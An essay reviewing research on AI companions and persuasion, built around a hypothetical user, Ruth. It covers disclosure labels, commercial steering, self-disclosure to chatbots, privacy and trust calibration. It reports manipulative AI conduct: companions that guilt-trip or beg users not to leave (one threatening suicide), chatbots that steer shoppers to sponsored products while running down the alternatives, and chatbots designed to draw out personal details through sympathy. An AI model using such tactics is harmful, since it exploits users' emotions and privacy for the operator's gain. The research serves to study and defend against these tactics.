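Suppose Ruth types goodnight at eleven and her AI companion replies, "Already? I was just about to tell you something." She stays another twenty minutes. If someone asked her during that time, she would say she was talking to software. But she may not wonder why the software produces lines like that, or who benefits when she stays.

In the erosion argument, her protection is knowing that it is software. Researchers who study advertising and selling have focused on a different protection, *persuasion knowledge*, which is what a person knows about who is trying to influence them, why, and with what tactics.

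### The persuasion knowledge model

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders and how they cope with them. In their model, people draw on knowledge of the topic, of the persuader (the "agent") and of persuasion itself. For example, a man buying a used car may know which engines wear out, that this dealer has a bad reputation, and that when the dealer mentions another buyer coming at four, he means to hurry him. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, say that knowledge of persuasion includes which tactics marketers use, how those tactics work on attention or emotion, when they are effective or appropriate, and what the firm is after.

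In these terms, knowing "this is a machine" is a small part of knowledge of the agent. Ruth can be certain of it without knowing who runs the machine, what they have set it up to achieve or how it might do so. Conversely, a user who wrongly believed that an employee was typing the replies could still see that the employee wanted to sell a subscription.

Friestad and Wright also held that an action changes its meaning once a person recognises it as a tactic. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant whose page on Yelp, a review site, lacks a hygiene grade. Someone who has never considered why a restaurant might leave the grade out will take the gap for an oversight or a glitch, while someone who has will suspect that the kitchen is dirty. Similarly, "I was just about to tell you something" may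 strike Ruth as affectionate until she notices that it is a cliffhanger. She might then find it irritating or funny, and it would probably keep her talking for less time.

Recognising a tactic doesn't always make people suspicious. Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which using their knowledge of persuasion tactics could lead people to find a persuader more credible. Ruth might notice that her companion praises her for every evening without a drink, understand why, and approve of the praise.

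Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, point out that Friestad and Wright had human persuaders in mind. A car dealer who wants a commission stands in front of the customer. In a companion app, the character who seems to want Ruth to stay is imaginary, and a language model writes its lines. The company that earns money from her never appears in the conversation, so she has to think of it herself to work out the motive.

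### Working out a motive takes attention

People don't always use the persuasion knowledge they have. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) compared people who were busy dealing with a salesperson with observers who had no other task. When the salesperson's ulterior motive was obvious, both groups took it into account. When it was less obvious, the busy people judged the salesperson more sincere than the observers did. The explanation is that people first take behaviour at face value and need extra effort to correct that impression. Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* use flattery to show how a motive can be more or less obvious, since flattery looks like a sales tactic before a purchase and much less like one afterwards.

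A user absorbed in a conversation is busy in this sense. Ruth is remembering a quarrel, crying, and deciding what to type next. If Campbell and Kirmani's result carries over to chatbots, she would miss subtle motives that she might spot while reading a friend's chat log. She should still notice a blatant one, as when the chatbot offers her the premium version while she is crying.

This suggests a better version of the erosion argument. Ruth can recall without effort that her companion is a machine, but inferring the purpose of each message takes effort every time. Emotional talk could therefore easily suppress that inference without affecting her knowledge that she is talking to a machine. However, this lapse would happen as readily in the first emotional conversation as in the hundredth. It could also end with the conversation, allowing her to see the tactic clearly afterward.

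Ruth opens her app hoping for comfort, and that frame of mind may matter as much as her attention. Kirmani and Zhu asked 129 students to write down either their hopes or their duties, then showed them an advertisement for a camera. Some students read that, according to an independent magazine, consumers had rated its pictures better than those of an unnamed "leading brand". Those who had written about hopes rated the camera 4.41 out of 7, while those who had written about duties rated it 3.23 and were more inclined to suspect the advertiser. When the advertisement said the company itself had run the study, both groups gave the camera low ratings (2.89 and 3.21). The ambiguous tactic therefore worked better on people who were looking for something good than on people who were on their guard.

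Conversation doesn't always make people less critical. Gurney and colleagues found that people judged a restaurant more harshly, and were more likely to remember that its hygiene grade was missing, when the omission came up in conversation than when they read the same information on a page. This held when the Google Assistant replaced a human host. But the participants were following recorded or scripted conversations between other people and the host or assistant, so they were closer to Campbell and Kirmani's observers than to Ruth.

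### An AI label and a statement of intent

If knowing that a chatbot is a machine helps people resist its arguments, an AI label might reduce its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with 1,500 UK adults. Each participant rated a policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers chose 60 policies on which an earlier study had found chatbots relatively persuasive. They told all participants that the conversation was outreach by a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them.

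The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only the pages around it differed. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card stating that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and banners above and below the chat repeated this throughout. The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. This disclosure stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, revealed that it had been told not to disclose that it was trying to persuade them, and quoted the instructions word for word.

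| | No label | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Sensed an attempt to persuade them (1–7 scale, estimated) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label had practically no effect on persuasion. Before collecting data, the researchers decided to treat any difference of up to 3.7 points as practically zero, and the results ruled out a larger one. The label also didn't make the chatbot seem noticeably colder or more manipulative. People did notice the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards.

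The intent disclosure cut the shift roughly in half. People who read it argued back more in their heads, rated the chatbot about five points colder and thought worse of the campaign behind it, but were hardly any angrier. They wrote 3.4 messages on average, compared with 3.0 in the group with no label, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller shift. Only 79.1% correctly recalled the disclosure, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took it in.

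The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group knew this, and 29.5% of them remembered a label they had never been shown. The experiment is therefore a good test of labelling but a poor test of whether knowing you are talking to a machine makes a difference, since almost nobody lacked that knowledge.

Boissin and colleagues (2025), cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, tested the effect of this knowledge more directly. They found that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who found that labelling a written message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. So there is little sign that believing they are dealing with a machine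 makes people harder to persuade. An AI label slightly reduced closeness in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, but people can feel a little less close to a chatbot and still find its arguments convincing.

It is less clear which part of the intent disclosure worked. The card revealed a purpose, a method and an order to conceal the purpose, and people might distrust anyone who was hiding something, whatever it was. Awareness of being persuaded may not have been the main reason it worked. The unlabelled group already half suspected persuasion, as people would when told they were talking to a campaign, and the disclosure raised that suspicion by little more than half a point on a seven-point scale. Some people may also have been as convinced as anyone else but reluctant to admit it after reading that the chatbot's goal was to change their minds. The researchers measured attitudes only right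 after the chat, so the experiment can't show whether the difference lasted.

### A general warning

People may not need to know a chatbot's exact instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that could apply to almost any chatbot. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

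The researchers ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's opinion, or in a randomly chosen direction if that opinion was near the middle of the scale. Each conversation lasted at least three exchanges.

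Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%). That figure includes some people in the Grok experiment who also learned which position the model had instructions to promote. The general warning alone reduced the change by 45.9%. The average reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the models had not changed people's opinions much to begin with.

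In the Grok experiment, naming the model's position in addition to the general warning made no significant difference. This doesn't conflict with the UK study, which had no group with only a general warning. Americans whose opinion was under attack could tell within a message or two which way the model was arguing, but many may not have considered that somebody could have instructed it to be one-sided. According to Chen Xing's notes, Campbell and Kirmani similarly found that prompting busy people to think about persuaders' motives beforehand made them more likely to infer those motives.

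The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. They seem to have read one conversation more critically without becoming more suspicious of AI in general, which is the effect persuasion knowledge should have. But the experiments don't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A warning that halves the influence of every argument would also halve the influence of good advice, such as Ruth's companion telling her to see a doctor about her drinking.

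### Why a "Sponsored" label hardly helped

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found a much weaker effect when they told shoppers about a chatbot's commercial aims. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one. The share was 26.8% when a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to steer people towards sponsored books.

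The researchers told another group at the start that the chatbot would promote some products, and they labeled each of those products "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The chatbot's sales pitch had raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points compared with a chatbot that made no pitch. The briefing and labels lowered that share by less than six points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

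The true reduction could be somewhat larger, as the margins of error allow for up to about 12 points, but even that would be well short of half the effect of the pitch. The two groups also came from separate studies, one in late January 2026 and the other in mid-February, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

Another explanation is that the labels identified the sponsored books but didn't warn shoppers that the chatbot was running down the others. It attached caveats to the unsponsored books far more often, or described them in a few flat words. These two techniques best predicted whether a person ended up with a sponsored book, though the researchers did not vary them experimentally. A shopper who discounted the praise for a labelled book would still have had a poor impression of the unlabelled ones.

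Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot was arguing. Their measure of how well people identified the promoted books supports this. It was 17.9% without labels and only 35.1% with them, even though the labels showed which books were promoted. Afterwards the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing and let participants exchange their book for a dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points whether or not people had seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

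Shoppers also had less reason to resist than people in the political experiments, who often had an opinion to defend. Most people choosing a novel have no position on it, and a randomly sponsored book may be as good as any other. Participants who had faced the sales pitch kept their books instead of taking the dollar about as often as everyone else. In some conversations the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, so information meant to warn people became another reason to choose the book.

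Ruth's evenings resemble the shopping task more than the political debates, because she comes to the app wanting something and isn't defending an opinion against it. Suppose her companion responded with delight whenever she planned an evening in with it, but with only a few polite words whenever she planned to see her sister. It would be using the same technique of underselling the alternative. An AI label wouldn't help her notice this, and telling her that the app earns money from her attention might not either.

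When Salvi and colleagues instructed the chatbot to hide its intent, it sold fewer sponsored books (40.7%), but people's score for identifying them fell to 9.5%. A company that wanted its promotion to go unnoticed might accept the lower sales.

### Three weeks with a recipe assistant

All these conversations were short. According to the persuasion knowledge model, people build up persuasion knowledge through experience, so a user could become harder to persuade over time as the same tactics recur. The erosion argument predicts the opposite, that growing familiarity makes people less wary.

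In *Persuasion at First Sight?* (2024), Ischen, Araujo and colleagues followed 242 people in the Netherlands for 15 weekdays. Each day a text-based assistant greeted them, asked what they felt like eating and suggested a recipe. On days 5, 10 and 15 it also recommended a lemonade by Belvoir, a little-known brand, to go with the meal. On those days participants rated their opinion of the brand and their trust in the assistant, including whether it put their interests first.

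Trust barely moved on a seven-point scale, from 4.76 on day 5 to 4.74 on day 10 and 4.81 on day 15. Opinions of the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.76 and then 4.91. People whose trust in the assistant was above their own average on day 10 tended to like the brand more on day 15. The researchers found no such link from day 5 to day 10, and none at any point between trust and later intentions to buy the lemonade.

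Ischen and colleagues conclude that an assistant's persuasiveness needs some interaction to develop. That may be true, but the study had no comparison group. People often come to like a brand just from seeing it repeatedly, so Belvoir might have gained as much from three printed advertisements. The researchers also suggest that people who trust an assistant are less critical of its persuasive intent, but they didn't measure persuasion knowledge, so the study can't show whether participants grew more or less alert to the recommendations.

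The trust result is more useful. Average trust in the assistant stayed flat over three weeks of friendly daily contact, even though it remembered people's diets and kept tailoring its suggestions. But the exchanges were not emotional. They followed a fixed structure of 10 to 12 messages about dinner, and nobody had a reason to confide in the assistant or feel bad about leaving it.

### When a companion won't say goodbye

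Companion apps do give people a reason to feel bad about leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found manipulative replies to over 37% of the farewells they examined on these apps. A goodbye is a natural moment for this tactic because it signals that the app is about to lose the user's attention. Manners also make it awkward to walk away from someone who is still talking.

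*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Most shared excerpts from their chats. Their companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers call such behaviour *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to build and look after relationships. The researchers recruited through online forums and approached people who had posted about their relationships, so these cases may be unusually dramatic.

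Knowing that the character is a machine gives a user little help here. If Ruth is playing a game of make-believe, comforting the character is part of the game. To see the plea as a way of keeping customers, she has to step outside the story and think about the company, just when the story is most demanding. Some users make that connection, as Zhang and Xie's interviewees did when they worried about subscriptions.

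Blatant pleading may also backfire. Campbell and Kirmani found that busy customers used their persuasion knowledge when the motive was obvious, and the motive is fairly obvious when a companion begs every night. The mild "Already?" would be harder to recognise as a tactic because friends say it too.

An intent disclosure might miss these tactics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions because they had told it to persuade people. But a companion chatbot that has learned from novels how abandoned lovers talk might plead with users without being told to. If the company then favoured whichever version kept users talking longest, the pleading could survive, and the company could publish its instructions truthfully without mentioning it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that a disclosure is only as reliable as what the operator chooses to report.

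### From a few turns to months of intimacy

In the experiments where warnings worked, participants talked with a chatbot about politics for a few turns. They had not talked to it before, told it nothing they would regret, and never spoke to it again. None of these experiments tested a warning on people who had spent weeks confiding in a companion chatbot.

A warning might do less for such people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect of a disclosure to weaken if users see it often enough to get used to it. A long-term user can also weigh a warning against her own experience. If Ruth read that her companion's goal was to keep her talking, she could remember dozens of evenings when talking had helped and decide, perhaps rightly, that the company's interest coincided with her own. But she would also have months of conversations to reinterpret, and could realise that the companion had something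 important to say only on nights when she tried to leave early.

The timing of the warning could matter more than its content. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less when a warning came just in time. For Ruth, that would mean seeing a notice when she says goodnight rather than when she installed the app.

Researchers who try this should measure how long users stay, rather than rely on what they think of the companion afterwards. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people learned halfway through a session that a chatbot had been secretly adapting to their bodily signals. They then rated it as less persuasive, but there was less evidence of a change in how much it shifted their attitudes. Because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, people may just have been getting tired of the chatbot. Even so,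 Ruth could learn to roll her eyes at "I was just about to tell you something" and still stay another twenty minutes.

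## Do people confide because they forget it is a machine, or because they remember?

Suppose Ruth tells her companion app something she has never told anyone, that last winter she drove home drunk with her nephew in the back seat. According to the erosion argument, she can say it because months of warm conversation have made the app seem like a person, and knowing that it is a machine no longer holds her back. But she may have told it because she knows it is a machine. It won't be disgusted or phone her sister, and she won't have to see it at Christmas.

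*Self-disclosure* is psychologists' term for telling someone personal or sensitive things about oneself. One explanation, which we might call the friend explanation, is that people disclose more to a machine as it comes to seem human. Another, the diary explanation, is that they disclose because a machine can't think less of them or gossip. If the diary explanation is right, the erosion argument has confiding backwards, since Ruth confides because she knows she is talking to software.

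### What each explanation predicts

| Change | Friend explanation | Diary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reminds the user that it is a machine | Confides less | Confides more, or the same if she already had it in mind |
| The designers make it more human-like | Confides more | Confides less |
| It comes to seem more human over months of use | Confides more | Confides less |

Both explanations could be true of the same person. Ruth may want to talk because the app is warm, and feel able to talk because nobody is there. The diary explanation also suits some subjects better than others. It fits the drunken drive, which she is ashamed of, better than it would fit a promotion, which she would want somebody to be pleased about.

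Even good evidence for the friend explanation would not show that people forget, since they might confide in a warm chatbot while knowing it is a machine. To support the erosion argument, an experiment would have to show that warmth leads people to confide by making them forget they are talking to a machine.

### A virtual interviewer

In 1996 Weisband and Kiesler pooled earlier studies and found that people disclosed more on computer forms than by traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. They suggested that a computer gives people a "sense of invulnerability to criticism, an illusion of privacy". In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested a computer interviewer that, unlike a form, could respond sympathetically.

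Researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist to talk to SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen. She asked questions such as how well they slept, and she nodded and said she was sorry to hear bad news. The researchers told some participants that a computer program was choosing her words. They told the rest that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing her lines. Regardless of what participants had been told, a person operated her in some sessions and a program in others. The researchers excluded some spoiled sessions and people who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who controlled her, which left 154 participants.

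People who believed SimSensei was automated were less afraid of being judged than those who believed a person controlled it (average scores of 16.5 and 18.6). They also did less to present themselves in a good light (56.3 and 59.8, p = 0.05). Who was really in control made no difference to either score. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies a modest effect of about 0.4.

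This supports the diary explanation, and some participants gave it themselves. One said, "A human being would be judgmental." But the study compared a machine with a stranger listening from another room. Another participant complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there," which is as much an objection to being overheard as to a human listener. A human interviewer whom people could see, and who had time to win their trust, might have done better than either.

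Gratch and colleagues also measured how people felt about disclosing rather than what they disclosed. In a later journal version of the study, led by Lucas, observers rated the interviews and judged people who believed the interviewer was automated more willing to disclose. USC Today reported that these people were "more honest about their symptoms". That is a stronger claim, because a person can be willing to talk and still leave out the worst part.

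A follow-up with soldiers suggests that both explanations are partly right. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, studied American service members who had just returned from Afghanistan. The service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on either the military's official health questionnaire, which goes on their records, or an anonymous version of it. Fear of the consequences can't explain why they told her more than they reported anonymously, so her sympathetic manner may have helped, or the fact that she asked in conversation. In a second, larger sample, a similar difference fell short of statistical significance.

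### When the label makes no difference

In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Annabell Ho describes asking how confiding in a chatbot compares with confiding in a person. In 2018 she, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had 98 people chat online about either their feelings or facts, with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. A person typed every reply, so only the belief about the partner differed. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that people who thought they had confided in a chatbot gained as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits as those who thought they had confided in a person. In both groups, talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts.

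With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But a larger experiment found much the same. In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 people disclosed to either a human or a chatbot, with high or low empathy. They rated their disclosures as equally intimate whether they talked to a human or a chatbot. They feared judgement less from the chatbot, as the diary explanation predicts, but trusted the human more.

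Only perceived anonymity directly affected how intimate people's disclosures were. The lower fear and the lower trust did not, so they don't seem to have simply cancelled out. This suggests a variation on the diary explanation, in which people confide in a chatbot as they might in a stranger on a train, who doesn't know their name and will never see them again. The comparison fits a companion app poorly, because Ruth's can refer to her sister by name and bring up the drunken drive next March.

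The students in Kleinert and colleagues' study also fit this pattern. Those who believed their partner was an AI wrote slightly less, but what they wrote was just as personal. None of these experiments suggests that people reveal much more or less in one conversation because of who they believe is listening.

### Human faces and human manners

Research on chatbot design gives limited support to the friend explanation. AIhub's *I am here to assist you today* (2021) summarises Ischen's finding that people who see a chatbot as more human-like worry less about privacy and disclose more to it. In one of the experiments behind this, *Privacy concerns in chatbot interactions* (2020), people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one, but no more than to an ordinary website, which they rated as just as human-like as the human-like chatbot. Few people can have mistaken a website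 for a person, so a high rating may partly reflect how pleasant and easy something was to use. These were also commercial exchanges, in which people gave details to get a recommendation rather than to confess something like drunk driving.

Studies disagree about whether people disclose more to a machine that seems human. Chen, Li and Ham (2024) list more than a dozen with conflicting results in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*. In one of them, Pickard and Roster (2020) found that people disclosed more to a faceless agent than to a human or an agent with a human-like face, and disclosed equally little to the other two. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, describes a counselling experiment in which people disclosed less to a chatbot with a visual interface. But *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Schlögl, 2023) describes a study of 178 people in which a chatbot represented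 by a human drew more disclosure than one represented by a robot or a plain circle.

An experiment by Sah and Peng (2015), also on Chen and colleagues' list, may explain some of the conflict. Human-like pictures on a website made people more conscious of how they appeared to others, and they disclosed less. Human-like language made the site feel more sociable, and people disclosed more. Perhaps a face reminds people that they can be seen, while friendly language makes them feel heard. If so, the diary explanation holds for how a machine looks and the friend explanation for how it talks.

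This rule isn't reliable. The human figure in Schlögl's study should have put people off, and Cox and Ooi (2022) found that a formal style could encourage people to disclose sensitive health information. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, people imagined using a chatbot and said how much they would tell it. They were willing to disclose more when its style was human-like, and most willing when its looks and manner matched, whether both were human-like or both mechanical. What people would type to a real chatbot may differ.

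Pickard and colleagues (2016) found that people would rather discuss negative and sensitive matters with an animated agent, and positive, unthreatening ones with a human interviewer. People had no clear preference for mildly sensitive topics. We should expect this if the diary explanation is right, because a listener who can't judge helps most when people have the most to be judged for.

A chatbot can also encourage disclosure by "disclosing" something itself, as relationship-seeking AI does when it claims experiences. When one person confides in another, the other tends to confide in return. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) finds mixed results for machines. One chatbot that talked about itself got users to share deeper thoughts over time, but in another study even deep disclosures by the chatbot failed to create intimacy.

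### Confiding over repeated sessions

Most of these experiments lasted one conversation, but the erosion argument is about change over time. In *From speaking like a person to being personal*, Araujo and Bol (2023) ran a longitudinal experiment in which 179 people had regular conversations with an agent that could personalise what it said. They tracked how much people disclosed about themselves, how human-like and trustworthy the agent seemed, and how risky it felt for privacy. They concluded that changes in these measures depended on how personalisation and repeated exposure to the agent interacted. Time alone is therefore a poor guide to what people will tell a machine, because it also matters how the machine uses what they told it before.

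Other studies have mixed results. In *Building long-term human–robot relationships*, people disclosed more and more over ten conversations in five weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Disclosure to the older chatbot Mitsuku fell, while in the UK trial the emotional-topics group's lead over the policy group in comfort with sharing grew. Rising disclosure fits the friend explanation. It also fits the diary explanation, because each secret that causes no embarrassment gives people more evidence that the machine is safe.

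Gratch and colleagues cite a finding by Vardoulakis that better separates the two explanations. Patients who repeatedly dealt with a virtual human presented themselves more flatteringly over time, while those who used a text-based system did so less. If the virtual human had come to seem more like a person, the patients responded by becoming more guarded, as people do with someone whose good opinion they want to keep. After a year, Ruth might likewise care enough about her companion's opinion of her to hide a relapse from it.

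### Chatbots that set out to collect personal details

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built chatbots to draw personal information out of people. They randomly assigned 502 participants to 12 chatbots, which combined four conversation styles with three language models. The benign style just chatted. The direct style asked for personal details outright, and the helpful style answered the user's question before asking. The sympathetic style also offered emotional support, told short stories about people with similar experiences and promised confidentiality. The researchers revealed the purpose only afterwards, and participants could then withdraw their data.

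The direct and helpful chatbots collected the most details. The sympathetic chatbot collected fewer, though still significantly more than the benign one. Zhan and colleagues still consider sympathy the most effective strategy, because people noticed less and lied less. They trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the benign one, and reported giving it false information about as rarely. By checking some of the answers against participants' recruitment profiles, the researchers confirmed 40 cases of false information. Of these, 33 came from people talking to a direct or helpful chatbot and only four from people talking to a sympathetic one.

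People were also far more likely to disclose personal details in a chat than on a form. When the researchers asked people to fill in such details for a more personalised conversation, 24% gave any, while more than 90% of those who talked to one of the prying chatbots disclosed something. The most common details were age, hobbies and country, so this mostly tested whether people let facts slip, not whether they share secrets.

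The participants had signed up to try a conversational AI, and nothing suggests they forgot this during the study, which took about 20 minutes. Sympathy still made them less guarded. One said it was like "chatting with a friend on a messaging app", which fits the friend explanation without implying that the participant forgot it was a machine.

A few people found the sympathetic chatbot's stories inauthentic because they came from a machine. One replied to a question with "You don't need it. You're just an AI". That remark fits neither explanation well. The user remembered they were talking to a machine and was less forthcoming as a result, because a program has no obvious use for the answer. Knowing it is a machine can therefore make a person feel safe, because it can't judge them, or suspicious of its questions. Which reaction comes first may depend on whether Ruth brings up the subject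 herself or the app asks her about it.

### Confiding and unhappiness

Confiding in other people is usually associated with closeness and well-being. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked whether the same is true of confiding in AI companions. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. Participants rated how comfortable they were sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots. They also answered six questions about their well-being, including their mood, loneliness and satisfaction with life.

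Among people who used the chatbots mainly for entertainment, practical help or curiosity, those more willing to disclose had slightly higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.08). Among people who mainly wanted companionship, those more willing to disclose had lower well-being (a coefficient of about −0.30, which is 0.38 lower).

This difference depends heavily on how the researchers defined companionship. Only 11.8% of participants, or roughly 133 people, chose companionship as their main use. When the researchers counted the 51% who described a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner", the difference shrank to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. They could not estimate the difference from the donated chats because the statistical model failed to converge.

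The survey asked everyone once, so it can't show whether confiding makes people unhappy, unhappy people confide more, or something else, such as a bereavement, causes both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. In the chats they analyzed, 60.8% of the conversations in which people disclosed the most involved emotional distress, and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People who write about wanting to die were presumably unhappy before they opened the app, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* therefore suggests more than the study can support. To find out whether confiding does harm, researchers would have to follow people over time or randomly assign some to confide.

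People with fewer friends and relatives they could talk to were also more willing to disclose to chatbots. This suggests that some people confide simply because they have nobody else to tell. Ruth could be in that position whether or not she remembers she is talking to a machine.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems which encourage disclosure make clear that the chatbot isn't a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. If the diary explanation is right, telling people that the chatbot isn't a person could lead them to disclose more. That would be welcome if they need to talk, but less welcome if the message was meant to protect their privacy.

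### The company behind the machine

Ruth may be talking only to a machine, but a company runs it. When she types that she drove drunk, her words don't stay in a drawer like a diary. They go to the company, which may store them, let staff review them or use them to train its next model. Models can also memorise parts of their training text. As Zhan and colleagues point out, researchers got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce people's names and phone numbers.

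The diary explanation is about whether people feel safe, even if they aren't. In the SimSensei experiment, a hidden person was listening and operating the interviewer for some of the people who believed she was automated. They were less afraid of being judged because they thought nobody was listening.

Users of a companion app can have more lasting misconceptions about their privacy. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. The authority found that in early 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no effective way to check users' ages. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

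A court can stop a company from deleting conversations even when the company wants to. In May 2025 an American court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. The order affected many people who had nothing to do with the case, and OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until late September.

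Some people do remember that someone will hold their data. In Zhan and colleagues' study, one participant gave a name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons", and others named a continent but not a country. Participants mostly took these precautions when the chatbot asked questions like a form, and gave real answers when it sympathised, although their words went to the same computers either way. Zhang and colleagues' chat histories are harder to interpret. About a fifth of their participants shared conversations, many of them intimate, for an extra $20. They had given informed consent and could choose what to share, so this may have been a considered decision to trust a university.

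Ruth's rule about her surname and employer shows that she once thought about who might see her words. But the rule protects her less each month. The app now has her sister's first name, the date of her divorce and the road she drove home on, which together might well identify Ruth. The conversations also include details about her sister and nephew, who never agreed to this.

To be careful about privacy, Ruth would have to remember that other people may be able to read what she types, which she can't learn from an AI label. The SimSensei experiment is again the nearest thing to a test. Half the participants learned that a colleague could see and hear them, and they became somewhat more afraid of being judged. The notice "Our staff may read this conversation" might therefore restrain Ruth more than "You are talking to an AI", though a colleague listening in the next room is easier to picture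 than an employee who might open a file next year.

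## Trust and reliance: does judgement of the machine's advice get worse?

One night Ruth asks her companion app whether she can stop drinking tomorrow. If she has been drinking heavily every day, stopping suddenly could give her seizures, so the app should tell her to see a doctor first. If it instead congratulates her and tells her to pour the bottles down the sink, her safety depends on her doubting it. According to the erosion argument, a year of warm conversation should have made her worse at doubting the app than she was in her first week.

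*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could come to harm. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as acting on a system's advice. Ruth could trust the app and never need its advice, or distrust it and follow its advice anyway because the doctor's surgery is closed. *Trust calibration* is how well her trust in the app matches the trust it deserves on the matter in hand. When calibration fails, people may rely on a system inappropriately, which Lee and See call *misuse*, or reject one that could have helped, which they call *disuse*. Rising trust is therefore not a problem in itself, because if Ruth began by ignoring good advice, trusting the app more would improve her calibration.

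### A hundred pieces of advice

Suppose the app gives Ruth 100 pieces of advice in the spring and another 100 in the autumn, and 80 of each 100 are right.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts | 75 of 80 (93.75%) | 79 of 80 (98.75%) |
| Wrong advice she accepts | 15 of 20 (75%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 18.75 points | 3.75 points |
| All advice she accepts | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

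The app's advice is no better in the autumn, but Ruth accepts more of it and has almost stopped distinguishing good advice from bad. A survey, or a count of how often she followed the app, would show only that her trust had risen. A researcher would have to know which pieces of advice were right to see that her calibration had fallen.

Ruth might not notice either. If a good decision means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, she makes 80 good decisions in the spring (75 plus 5) and 80 in the autumn (79 plus 1). Whether she is worse off depends on how serious the mistakes are. Following four more good suggestions about dinner would not make up for following one bad suggestion about alcohol.

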